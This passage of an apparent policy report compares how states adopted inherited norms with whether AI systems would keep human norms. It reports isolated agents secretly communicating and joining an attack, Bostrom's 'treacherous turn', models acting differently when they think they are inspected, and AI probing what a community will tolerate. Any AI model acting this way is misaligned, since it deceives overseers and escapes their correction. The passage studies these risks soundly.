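AI systems may also learn norms from each other, since many agents will spend more time with other agents than with people. Groups of agents can settle on conventions that nobody designed. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) summarizes experiments published by Ashery and colleagues in 2025, in which groups of agents developed their own naming conventions and biases, and a minority could change a group's established conventions. A newcomer to such a group might learn its norms perfectly while moving further from human ones.

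Influence among AI agents can also be harmful. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with one another during a test in July, and that many had joined an attack on another company. This shows that a developer cannot assume it is its agents' only audience. It does not prove that the agents socialized one another, because copies of similar models may reach the same decision separately.

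People may also treat machine newcomers differently from human ones. Yasseri and colleagues note that people may expect an artificial partner to cooperate but feel less obliged to cooperate in return. They describe a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues in which people played a repeated game with either a person or a program. The programs were better at getting people to cooperate, but lost this advantage when players learned they were programs. The prospect of equal treatment may also be missing for AI systems. Japan reformed its courts because it expected the powers to eventually treat it as an equal. An AI system has no such offer, so the desire for full membership that led many states to follow norms may not give it a reason to do so.

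### The case for optimism

States have often kept norms without sharing the interests of those who made them. Dozens of countries gave women the vote without having movements like those that had won it elsewhere. Nigeria gave up Bakassi under a rule about borders that Europeans had drawn for their own convenience. If a newcomer can adopt a norm for its own reasons, an AI system might keep norms that grew out of human needs, such as honesty or respect for property, even though it cannot go hungry or be robbed. This argument about AI is this report's inference, and the scholars who studied these states do not make it.

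Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and co-author of NormGym and *Reading the Room*, argues in the title of a 2026 chapter that AI can be governed "only if we build normatively competent AI". She means systems that can detect what a community punishes and adjust to it. Such systems could follow norms that change or differ from place to place, which no fixed list of rules could cover. But they could also use this competence to find out how much a community will tolerate, as a skilled lobbyist does with a committee.

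The historical support is also weaker than it first appears. African rulers did not share the interests of the Europeans who drew their borders, but they had their own interest in keeping those borders. Polish judges who defended their independence were also defending their jobs. In nearly every case where a state upheld an inherited norm, someone inside the state gained from it. The record therefore shows that a newcomer can uphold a norm without sharing its founders' interests, but not that it can do so without any interest of its own. Nobody yet knows whether an AI system would have an interest that served the same purpose.

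Training might make up for this. If it can produce a settled disposition to keep a norm, the system would keep it without needing an interest in doing so, much like a state that takes a rule for granted. Developers can measure the results of training and try again, at least for conduct that their tests can cover, whereas the European Union had to hope that officials in ministries it did not control would internalize its norms.

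### The case for suspicion

States have also complied with norms while they needed something and then stopped. Japan cared for its Russian prisoners while it was seeking recognition, but a generation later it starved and killed prisoners. Orbán's government dismantled judicial independence once Hungary was safely inside the European Union. On this reading, good conduct from an AI system that people can still retrain, restrict or switch off is weak evidence of how it would behave if they couldn't.

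Nick Bostrom made a similar argument about AI without relying on the history of states. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he described a "treacherous turn", in which a system cooperates while it is weak because cooperation serves its aims, and stops once it is strong enough to succeed without cooperating. The comparison with how states behaved after their rewards ended is again this report's inference. In both cases, observers mistake compliance for an end when it is a means.

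Bostrom's argument requires the system to have lasting aims for which human approval is useful. Historians can document such aims for Japan or for Fidesz, but the evidence for language models is indirect. The finding by Apollo Research and OpenAI fits the sceptical view, because a calculating newcomer would behave differently when it thought it might be inspected. The finding also fits a model that has no plan beyond its current task and has learned in training to answer especially carefully in situations that resemble tests. Both would be equally unreliable when unobserved, but only the calculating newcomer would be waiting for an opportunity.

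The record of states doesn't support blanket suspicion of newcomers either. Most of the countries that joined the European Union with Hungary kept their courts independent, and the new members mostly went on obeying its market rules after accession. Part of the reason they didn't defect when they could have is that they still had something to lose, such as subsidies and trade. People will have similar leverage over AI systems for as long as they can detect a breach and correct the system responsible, which requires checking work that may become too fast or too complicated for them to follow.

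The sceptical argument also needs adjusting because the rewards end at a different time. Hungary's largest reward ended on a known date, years after it had begun to comply. A model's training rewards end before most people use it, so it behaves well in ordinary use without them. That is weaker evidence than the same behaviour from a state, because training shaped the model for situations much like those of ordinary use. The nearest equivalent to a sponsor's departure would be an unfamiliar task in which breaking a norm helped, no instruction mentioned the norm, and the model had good reason to think that nobody would check.
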